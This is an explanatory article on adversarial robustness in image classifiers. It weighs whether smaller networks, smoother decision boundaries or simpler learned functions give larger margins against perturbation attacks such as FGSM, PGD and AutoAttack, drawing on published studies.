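# Are smaller neural networks more robust to adversarial perturbation? Model size and the smoothness of decision boundaries

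## Adversarial perturbations, robustness and model size: the terms of the question

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified it differently. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Sound and malware classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

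Researchers disagree about whether larger neural networks are more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Chen, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a large parameter space as "one of the main suspects" and lists published findings that contradict one another. The suspicion rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On this view, a large network fits its training data with a needlessly complicated rule. A theorem called the law of robustness suggests the opposite, since it links smooth fits to large parameter counts.

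### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each class. It labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The raw scores are called logits (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights on the connections between its units.

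The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set of all x where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). The label switches only where those two scores are also the highest. If the input has n pixels, this boundary is generally a surface of n − 1 dimensions, so two-dimensional drawings of it can mislead.

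The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the same quantity as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions, and only very strong random noise fools most networks. A network can therefore tolerate strong random noise and still have a tiny margin, because the boundary is close in one particular direction.

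Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation in one of two norms. The l2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker may make in the chosen norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to 0.01. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allowed 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As Carlini and Wagner concede, neither norm perfectly measures what people notice.

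Three percentages describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Perturbation stability is the share of inputs whose label, right or wrong, does not change under attack. These measures can differ widely. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label has 100% stability but, with ten equally common classes, a robust accuracy of 10%.

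### A linear example

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how much robustness depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and let the sign of f(x) decide between two labels. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, so to reach it the attacker must change x enough to bring f(x) to zero.

Under the l2 norm, the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to w. Moving one unit along it changes f by ‖w‖₂, the l2 length of the weight vector, so the margin is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes f by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the margin is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁.

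With 10,000 weights of size 1 and an input where f(x) = 100, ‖w‖₂ is √10,000 = 100 and ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, so the margin is 1 in l2 and 0.01 in l-infinity. Both numbers describe the same perturbation, because changing each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 gives an l2 length of 1. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and f would typically move by about 1, far less than the 100 required.

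Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, without any exotic nonlinearity. A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate, so the one in the example has 10,000 parameters and 10,000 inputs, and the example cannot show which number matters. In a deep network, the number of parameters can change while the number of inputs stays fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the relevant gradient norm grows with the square root of the input dimension, whatever the network's layout.

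### Attacks

Calculating a deep network's margin exactly requires too much computation, so experimenters use attacks to search for perturbations. A successful attack proves that the boundary lies within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size:

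x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is the best possible l-infinity attack on a two-class linear classifier, but it is crude against a deep network because the gradient may change direction between the original input and the perturbed one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and, if the perturbed input has left the allowed region, moves the input back to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in that region and, for a harsher test, restart it several times. For one of their MNIST networks, measured accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

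The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, rather than fixing a budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the wrong class's logit is not the largest. Carlini and Wagner used it against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on 100% of images. Failures like those of the earlier attacks often come from gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look more robust than it is.

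*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the third (FAB) looks for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth (Square Attack) uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

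All but Square Attack are white-box attacks, meaning that they use the target model's own parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, which is usually weaker, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images. A transfer result thus depends on how similar the two models are as well as on the target's margins, which complicates comparisons between large and small targets.

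### Two ways of training

Standard training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss on unaltered examples small. Nothing in that objective mentions the distance to the boundary. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the objective, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here y is the correct label and δ is any perturbation within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimization over the network's parameters. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed examples, and repeats with the next batch. With seven PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10, each update takes roughly eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

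Goodfellow and colleagues had used a lighter version that weighted clean examples and their FGSM counterparts equally. It lowered one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though FGSM is a weak test. Whether size helps could easily depend on which of the two objectives the network is trained on, so results from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

### The Lipschitz constant and the margin it guarantees

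Attacks give an upper bound on the margin, and the Lipschitz constant L of a function can give a lower bound. L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input; *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) calls it "a bound on the slope". If the sign of a single score f decides between two classes, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/L can change the predicted class. In the linear example, L equals ‖w‖₂ for l2 perturbations and ‖w‖₁ for l-infinity perturbations, and the lower bound equals the margin.

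With several classes, what counts is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. (Many papers call this gap the margin too. Here "margin" always means a distance in input space, and "score gap" means the difference in logits.) Suppose the attacker moves the input by a distance d in l2. The vector of logits then moves by at most Ld, and the most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the top logit and raise its rival equally, which closes the gap by √2·Ld. Hence the guaranteed radius in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026):

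guaranteed l2 margin = score gap / (√2·L)

For l-infinity, each logit can move by the full Ld, so the divisor becomes 2L. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states this result alongside the l2 one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship early on to certify large networks and train them for better certificates.

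A large score gap is not evidence of robustness unless L is also known. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both the gap and L ten times larger but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The guarantee can also be very loose, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the function may be much flatter near the data.

### What "smaller" can mean

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent, and experimenters vary it in ways that are not always equivalent. The crudest measure is the number of parameters. Width is the number of units in each layer (or filters, in a convolutional network), and depth is the number of layers.

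Mądry and colleagues varied the width of their networks. On MNIST, they started with two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled the width of each layer. On CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a residual network ten times wider. Most weights connect two widened layers, so this multiplies the parameter count by roughly a hundred.

Which of two networks is smaller can depend on whether size means width or depth. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares a network with two layers of 100 neurons, one with two layers of 1,000, and one with four layers of 100. The four-layer network is deeper than the one with two layers of 1,000, but it is narrower and has fewer weights between its layers (30,000 compared with a million).

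A "smaller" network can also be one that has been pruned. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) remove filters or whole layers from a convolutional network. A pruned network can keep weights learned by the larger one, so it may not behave like a network of the same size trained from scratch.

Comparisons between different architectures are the hardest to interpret. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average perturbation needed to fool two ImageNet classifiers, relative to the norm of the image, and found 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet is much deeper and has roughly a tenth of the parameters. Its lower robustness could reflect its greater depth, its fewer parameters, or any of the many other differences between the two designs.

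A network is "overparameterised" if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. This depends on the training set as well as the network's size, so a network can be overparameterised on Chen and colleagues' 3,000 MNIST training images but not on a larger set.

### The argument

The case for smaller networks is an old one. Goodfellow and colleagues were already arguing against explanations that blamed extreme nonlinearity and insufficient regularisation (restraining a model during training so that it does not overfit) for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) summarises a related idea, Tanay and Griffin's "boundary tilting", in which an overfitted boundary extends past the region that the data occupy and may lie close alongside it. Applied to model size, the argument has three steps.

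1. A network with more parameters learns a more complex function.
2. A more complex function has a rougher decision boundary.
3. A rougher decision boundary lies closer to the data, so a smaller perturbation crosses it.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes the third link, in which more complex decision boundaries make a classifier easier to attack. In that paper, however, the added complexity comes from more input dimensions and more classes.

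The first link concerns the function that training finds, which may be far simpler than the most complicated one the network could represent. The other two depend on what "rougher" means. Boundary roughness is how sharply or how often the boundary bends near the data, and researchers measure it in different ways. Paiton and colleagues compute curvature at points on the boundary, with a positive sign where it bows towards the input. *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region* (2022) cites work that ties the boundary's complexity to the number of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a network behaves as a linear function. Depth and width set the maximum number of regions. The two measures need not rise together, because a boundary made of thousands of flat pieces can still be almost flat overall.

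## The Occam's razor argument: does a larger network learn a more complex function?

The idea that a network with more parameters learns a more complex function comes from classical statistics. Suppose someone measures 20 points on a smooth curve, each with a small error. A straight line has two parameters and can follow only the general trend. A polynomial of degree 19 has 20 parameters, so it can overfit the data by passing through every point exactly, errors included, and it may swing wildly between the points.

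Occam's razor, in its classical form, is the rule that among models that fit the data equally well, we should prefer the simplest. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) describes the Bayesian reasoning behind it. A model that could fit many different datasets has to spread its probability thinly across them. A more restricted model that still fits the observed data gives that data a higher probability, so the fit is stronger evidence for that model. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) extends the diagnosis of overfitting to adversarial examples, treating their prevalence as a sign of "overly complicated" boundaries.

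### Fitting noise

*How benign is benign overfitting?* proves that a classifier that fits wrong labels exactly can be vulnerable almost everywhere, even if it does well on unaltered test inputs. For example, suppose the inputs fall into ten tight clusters of radius ρ, each with a tenth of the data and a single true class, and 1% of the training labels, chosen at random, are wrong. With about 5,300 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits the training set exactly gives the wrong answer at that example, and every other point in the cluster lies within 2ρ of it. When every cluster contains such an example, an attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can fool the classifier on every input.

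Real datasets do contain such labelling errors, and the same paper shows several in MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the theorem concerns exact fitting, so a small network that fits the wrong labels is as exposed as a large one, and a large network that doesn't fit them avoids this source of vulnerability. Extra parameters matter up to the point where the network can fit every label, and the theorem gives no reason to expect further harm beyond it. Memorised noise also can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, since classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than it alone would make them.

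### What VC dimension bounds

Statisticians measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For classifiers with two labels, this is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label three points in all eight possible ways if the points are not in a row, but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

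A classical theorem uses the VC dimension, D, to bound overfitting. With N training examples, the test error is unlikely to exceed the training error by much more than √(D/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound over every classifier in the class. For overparameterised networks, D is usually so large that the bound is uninformative and doesn't determine whether the network overfits.

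Even a useful VC bound would be little guide to robustness, because it assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs after seeing the classifier. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs a class that has finite VC dimension, and so is learnable in the ordinary sense, but that no "proper" learning rule can learn robustly. A proper rule must return a classifier from the class. The VC dimension in that example is just 1, as *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out. A rule that may return a classifier from outside the class can succeed, though it sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

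VC dimension also does not always match how simple a classifier's boundary looks. *How benign is benign overfitting?* compares straight lines with a class whose boundaries look much more complicated, on data that both can separate. Every line that fits the data has an adversarial error of at least 0.05% at the chosen perturbation budget, while the other class reaches zero, even though its VC dimension is lower by one. The guaranteed difference in error is tiny, so the example shows that "simple" is ambiguous more than it explains real failures.

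### Why counting parameters misleads

The number of parameters in a model does not determine how complex its function is. A classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(θx) has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of any size that it can label in every possible way as θ varies. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) mentions a model whose output depends only on the sum of its parameters, so a thousand parameters give it no more flexibility than one.

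Maddox and colleagues also prove a more general result for linear models with k parameters and n training examples, where n is less than k. The data can determine at most n directions in parameter space, which leaves at least k − n directions along which the parameters can move without changing any prediction on the training data. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, there are at least 999,000 such directions. Something other than the data has to determine the parameters' values along these directions, and whether the fitted function is simple or complex depends on how it does so.

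### Networks that start out simple

Large networks tend to represent simple functions before training begins, which partly answers the question. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with random weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. For wide networks and large n, an attacker must flip at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits on average to change the class. If the bits flip at random, the average number needed grows in proportion to n and was about n/3 in simulations. For a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible classifiers, an attacker needs one flip on average, and random flipping takes two.

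A rough calculation explains why an attacker needs far fewer bit flips than chance to change the sign of the network's output. Flipping one bit moves the output by about 1/√n. Random moves partly cancel, so h flips shift the output by about √(h/n), and h must be comparable to n before the sign changes. The attacker instead picks the best of n bits at each step, which makes each move larger by a factor of about √(ln n). These moves all go in the same direction, so about √(n/ln n) steps are enough.

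For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the formula gives 4.3 flips if an attacker chooses the pixels and about 260 if they are chosen at random. De Palma and colleagues then trained networks with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones in black-and-white MNIST images. On average, test images that the networks classified correctly were 10.5 flips from the nearest image with the other label, while misclassified images were 2.3 flips away. For random bit strings the distance stayed close to 4.3, so the networks had larger margins around the kind of data they had learned.

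This is evidence against the first step of the argument for smaller networks, because the proof relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as width goes to infinity, so it applies best to the widest networks. But the result is poor evidence that simple functions are robust. Ten pixels out of 784 is a small change, and the share of the input that an attacker must alter shrinks as n grows. The parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, is an even clearer case, because a very short program can compute it, yet flipping any single bit changes its answer.

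### An inbuilt Occam's razor

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, asked why a network that can represent almost any function usually learns one that works on new data. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a compression algorithm can make the list of its outputs. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost certain to be complex. But a network with random weights produces any particular function of complexity K with a probability of roughly 2^−K. The two factors cancel, so the network is about as likely to express a simple function as a complex one.

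A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the probability fell only as 2^−0.9K, the functions with complexity 110 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those with complexity 10.

To test whether the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. The networks saw the correct labels for 64 inputs and had to predict the rest, so 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that chooses among these at random does no better than guessing. The researchers weakened the bias in some networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. Networks with a strong bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. Networks with a weak bias typically learned a function more complex than the target, and they made many more errors than the strongly biased networks when the target was simple.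 All the networks had ten layers of 40 units, so parameter count cannot explain the difference.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the first step directly. They set a ceiling on the complexity of the functions a learner could return, then raised it. Once the ceiling passed the complexity of the target, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the error of the network with a strong bias toward simple functions hardly changed.

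However, adding layers to fully connected networks with tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, increased the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the "chaotic regime", in which a random network's bias towards simple functions is weaker. Depth and large initial weights both push a tanh network further into this regime. In the seven-bit experiments, the size of the initial weights barely affected this bias in ReLU networks. So a network made larger by adding layers may learn a more complex function if its initial weights are badly chosen. All of these experiments measured errors on unaltered inputs, and none included an attack.

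### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its test error often rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. If more parameters always meant a more complex fit, the error should keep rising once the model is large enough to fit noise. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates double descent with polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 predicts well, one of degree 20 predicts badly, and one of degree 1,000 predicts well again.

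The usual explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters can fit the data in essentially one way, even if the resulting function is contorted. A model with many more parameters can fit the data exactly in many ways, and the fitting procedure can settle on a smooth one. Dubova and colleagues call this preference "implicit regularisation" because it isn't explicitly specified.

Maddox and colleagues reproduced double descent by widening a ResNet18, a standard deep residual network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. The share of misclassified images showed this hump only after they corrupted 20% of the training labels. Whether a mid-sized network misclassifies more images than somewhat smaller or larger ones thus depends on how much noise there is to fit. These curves describe performance on unaltered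 test images, so a very wide network could be past the hump and still have small margins.

### Effective dimensionality

Maddox and colleagues propose replacing the parameter count with effective dimensionality, which estimates how many parameters the data have actually pinned down. It starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue λ_i of this matrix is the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space. If λ_i is large, a small step in that direction quickly spoils the fit. If it is near zero, the parameters can move a long way at almost no cost. The effective dimensionality is

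N_eff = sum over i of λ_i / (λ_i + z)

where z is a positive constant that the experimenter picks. A direction with curvature far above z adds about 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below z adds about 0.

A network with five parameters might have eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0.01. With z = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.01, so N_eff is about 2.4. A wider network with the same five eigenvalues and a million more equal to zero would also have an effective dimensionality of about 2.4.

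The flat directions seem to have little effect on the network's predictions. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate points on a two-dimensional spiral. A large step through the 500 flattest directions left the label of every point unchanged, while a step about a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially moved the decision boundary. In the ResNet18 experiment, effective dimensionality closely followed the test loss and fell as the network grew past the size at which it could fit the training data. Among convolutional networks that fitted the training data, however, wide and shallow ones had higher effective dimensionality and higher test loss than deeper ones.

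The measure has weaknesses. It depends on the choice of z, and raising z from 1 to 10 lowers the value in the five-parameter example from 2.4 to 1.5. The value can also change when the function does not. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output the same but alters the Hessian. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation. More important for robustness, the Hessian describes the effect of changing the parameters, whereas an attacker changes the input.

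In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) tested whether the measure predicts robustness anyway in common image classifiers. They compared three or more sizes within each family of models, including ResNet, ShuffleNetV2, VGG and YOLOv8, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the much larger ImageNet. In most families, effective dimensionality fell as the number of parameters rose. The exceptions were ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on both CIFAR datasets, where it stayed roughly level or showed no clear trend.

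Khachaturov and Mullins then attacked the models with PGD and AutoAttack at l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They divided each model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5. Models with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy. ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR were again the main exceptions, and under PGD some VGG models were more robust at higher effective dimensionality. Parameter count was a weaker predictor of robustness than effective dimensionality. Larger models tended to be more robust within a family, sometimes only marginally, but size was a poor predictor across families.

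The pattern was clearer for adversarial training. Nearly every robust training method lowered effective dimensionality compared with standard training. After removing outliers, mainly poorly trained models, Khachaturov and Mullins found that across differently trained versions of three residual networks, a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality went with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of accuracy kept.

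Khachaturov and Mullins present these results only as correlations. Within a family, size, clean accuracy and effective dimensionality all tend to change together, so the data don't show which of them affects robustness. They also tested only fairly small models. Still, the results count against equating more parameters with more complexity. In most of the families, the larger models were simpler by this measure, and the simpler models were usually more robust.

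### When more complexity went with more robustness

A different measure of simplicity gives almost the opposite result. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied how complex a function a network tends to learn while keeping its size fixed. They used three image encoders from CLIP, an OpenAI system trained on images paired with text: the residual networks RN50 and RN101, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the residual networks, they replaced each ReLU with an adjustable version that has the ordinary sharp corner at β = 1 and a rounder one at lower values. In the transformer, they rescaled the normalisation layers by a factor γ, where lower values favour simpler functions. They then fine-tuned each version on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

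Their measure of simplicity, the simplicity ratio, divides the output's sensitivity to an image's low-frequency components by its sensitivity to the high-frequency components. Low-frequency components are gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high-frequency components are fine detail. A higher ratio means a simpler function. The table gives the accuracy of each network at the two ends of its range, in per cent. The PGD and MI-FGSM attacks had an l-infinity budget of 0.03. MI-FGSM is an iterated version of FGSM with momentum.

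| Network and setting | Simplicity ratio | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50, β = 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 41.2 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| RN50, β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 3.6 |
| RN101, β = 1.0 | 0.57 | 96.9 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| RN101, β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 97.0 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16, γ = 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16, γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 90.6 |

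The simpler version of every network was 7 to 15 percentage points less robust under both gradient attacks, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Chang and colleagues explain this by citing a remark by Mądry and colleagues that separating perturbed examples takes a more complicated boundary than separating clean ones. That explains why a robust classifier might have to be complex, but not why extra complexity should make a network more robust when it was trained only on clean examples.

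The attacks may also have worked less well on the more complex versions. Smoothing a ReLU may give an attacker more reliable gradients without moving the boundary any closer. The choice of attack made a large difference. RN50 with β = 1 kept 88.3% accuracy under the basic iterative method, an iterated gradient attack, but 27.5% under MI-FGSM at the same budget. Even the lowest of these figures is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack could change the ranking.

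Pixle, which rearranges pixels within the image based on the classifier's scores, is a useful cross-check because it uses no gradients. Accuracy under Pixle followed no single trend, peaking at β = 0.9 for RN50, β = 0.8 for RN101 and γ = 1.0 for the transformer. Chang and colleagues conclude only that different attacks interact differently with simplicity bias. Moving a pixel can change the value at that position by far more than 0.03, so a network with a large l-infinity margin can still fail against Pixle, and one with a small margin can withstand it. But the simplest version of each residual network was also the weakest against Pixle, and the gap was large for RN50, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the whole effect in these networks.

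Chang and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Khachaturov and Mullins because the two studies measure different things. A network can be insensitive to most changes in its parameters and still respond strongly to fine detail in an image.

### Which razor survives

Dubova and colleagues distinguish between models that are simple because they have few components and those that are simple because they can fit few patterns. Counting parameters measures the first kind of simplicity, and it fails as a guide to the function a network learns. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support applying Occam's razor to the learned function instead. They suggest that when the target is simple, a learner that strongly prefers simple functions makes fewer errors, even if it can represent many complex ones.

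Even that is too loose for robustness, as the parity function shows. The definition of simplicity has to involve the input. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* suggests a version of Occam's razor that favours functions that change little under small perturbations of the input, rather than networks of a particular size. By that standard, the larger of two networks can easily be the simpler one.

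## Does a smoother decision boundary lie further from the data?

Even if a larger network did learn a more complex function, the case for smaller networks would also require that the extra complexity make the decision boundary rougher and that a rougher boundary pass closer to the data. A wiggly line drawn between two groups of points seems likelier than a straight one to pass close to some of them, but whether this holds for decision boundaries depends on which of at least four meanings of "smooth" is used. A boundary can be smooth in one sense and rough in another.

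### Four meanings of "smooth"

Low curvature means that the boundary bends gently. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, and a straight line has curvature zero. In a space of n pixels, a boundary bends by different amounts in different directions, so it has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues compute these from the first and second derivatives of the difference between two logits. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use a worst-case definition. On each side of the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it at a point p without crossing it. If q(p) is the radius of the smaller of the two balls, the curvature of the whole boundary is

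κ = 1 / (smallest q(p) over all boundary points p)

A single sharp bend anywhere therefore makes κ large.

A boundary can also be smooth in the sense that it divides the input space into few regions. Counting regions in thousands of dimensions is impractical, so Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, run the network on a grid of points in the plane through three training images. The plane's fragmentation is the number of connected patches with a single predicted class. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) uses 2,500 evenly spaced points per plane and averages the count over 500 planes.

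Thickness describes how gradually the output changes across the boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, draw a straight segment from a training image to an adversarial example computed from it. Let g be the probability of the original class minus the probability of the attacker's target class. Then

thickness = average length of the part of the segment where α < g < β

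With their usual settings, α = 0 and β = 0.75, this is the stretch between an even split and a fairly confident prediction.

The fourth property is a large margin, which experimenters estimate with attacks. Only the margin determines whether a perturbation of a given size can change the label, so curvature, fragmentation and thickness matter for robustness only if they predict the margin.

### Flat boundaries close to the data

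A flat boundary can have a tiny margin. Suppose one class is the point (1, 0) and the other is (−1, 0). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them with an l2 margin of 1. The boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 is equally flat and also separates them, but its margin is only 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01. Moving the first point to (1, −0.01) puts it on this boundary.

This can happen because the data do not vary along x₂, so a large weight on x₂ costs nothing in accuracy. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the mechanism boundary tilting. They also calculated how many predictions change if the data do vary a little in that direction. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along the direction that separates the classes and a small variance v along the direction of the tilt. Tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle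 θ₂ changes the predicted label of this share of inputs:

(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

If v is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, so test accuracy on unaltered inputs would be almost the same. But margins are roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle, so they shrink by a factor of about six.

Overfitting can reduce robustness by tilting the decision boundary, without making it rough. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines with different amounts of regularisation. With strong regularisation, the boundary approached the one halfway between the average images of the two classes. With very weak regularisation, it tilted to fit the training data more closely, and the classifier became much easier to attack. All of these boundaries were flat, and regularisation did not change the number of weights.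 The intuition that overfitting is dangerous may therefore be right even where roughness is the wrong explanation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training helps by removing this kind of tilt.

### When robustness needs a more complicated boundary

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with a picture of a straight line separating two sets of points. The square around each point contains every input that an attacker can reach within an l-infinity budget. The line cuts through some of the squares, so the attacker can push those points across it. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend.

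For example, if class A lies at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and class B at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), the best straight line is x₂ = x₁ + 0.5. Its l-infinity margin is 0.25 at all six points. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest of the six points has a staircase boundary, with infinite curvature at its corners. The boundary runs horizontally at x₂ = 0.5 as far as x₁ = 0.5, rises to x₂ = 1.5, runs horizontally to x₁ = 1.5, and rises again to x₂ = 2.5. Every l-infinity margin doubles to 0.5, and every l2 margin rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

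The larger margins depend on the staircase's position as well as its shape. Moving the same staircase up by 0.4 would leave the point (0, 1) with a margin of only 0.1.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues used the same arrangement, with discs in place of points, to compare straight lines with more complicated boundaries. To check which kind of boundary trained networks learn, they also trained three ReLU networks of different widths and depths for 200 epochs on a two-class problem made of blobs in a plane. They compared these networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example.

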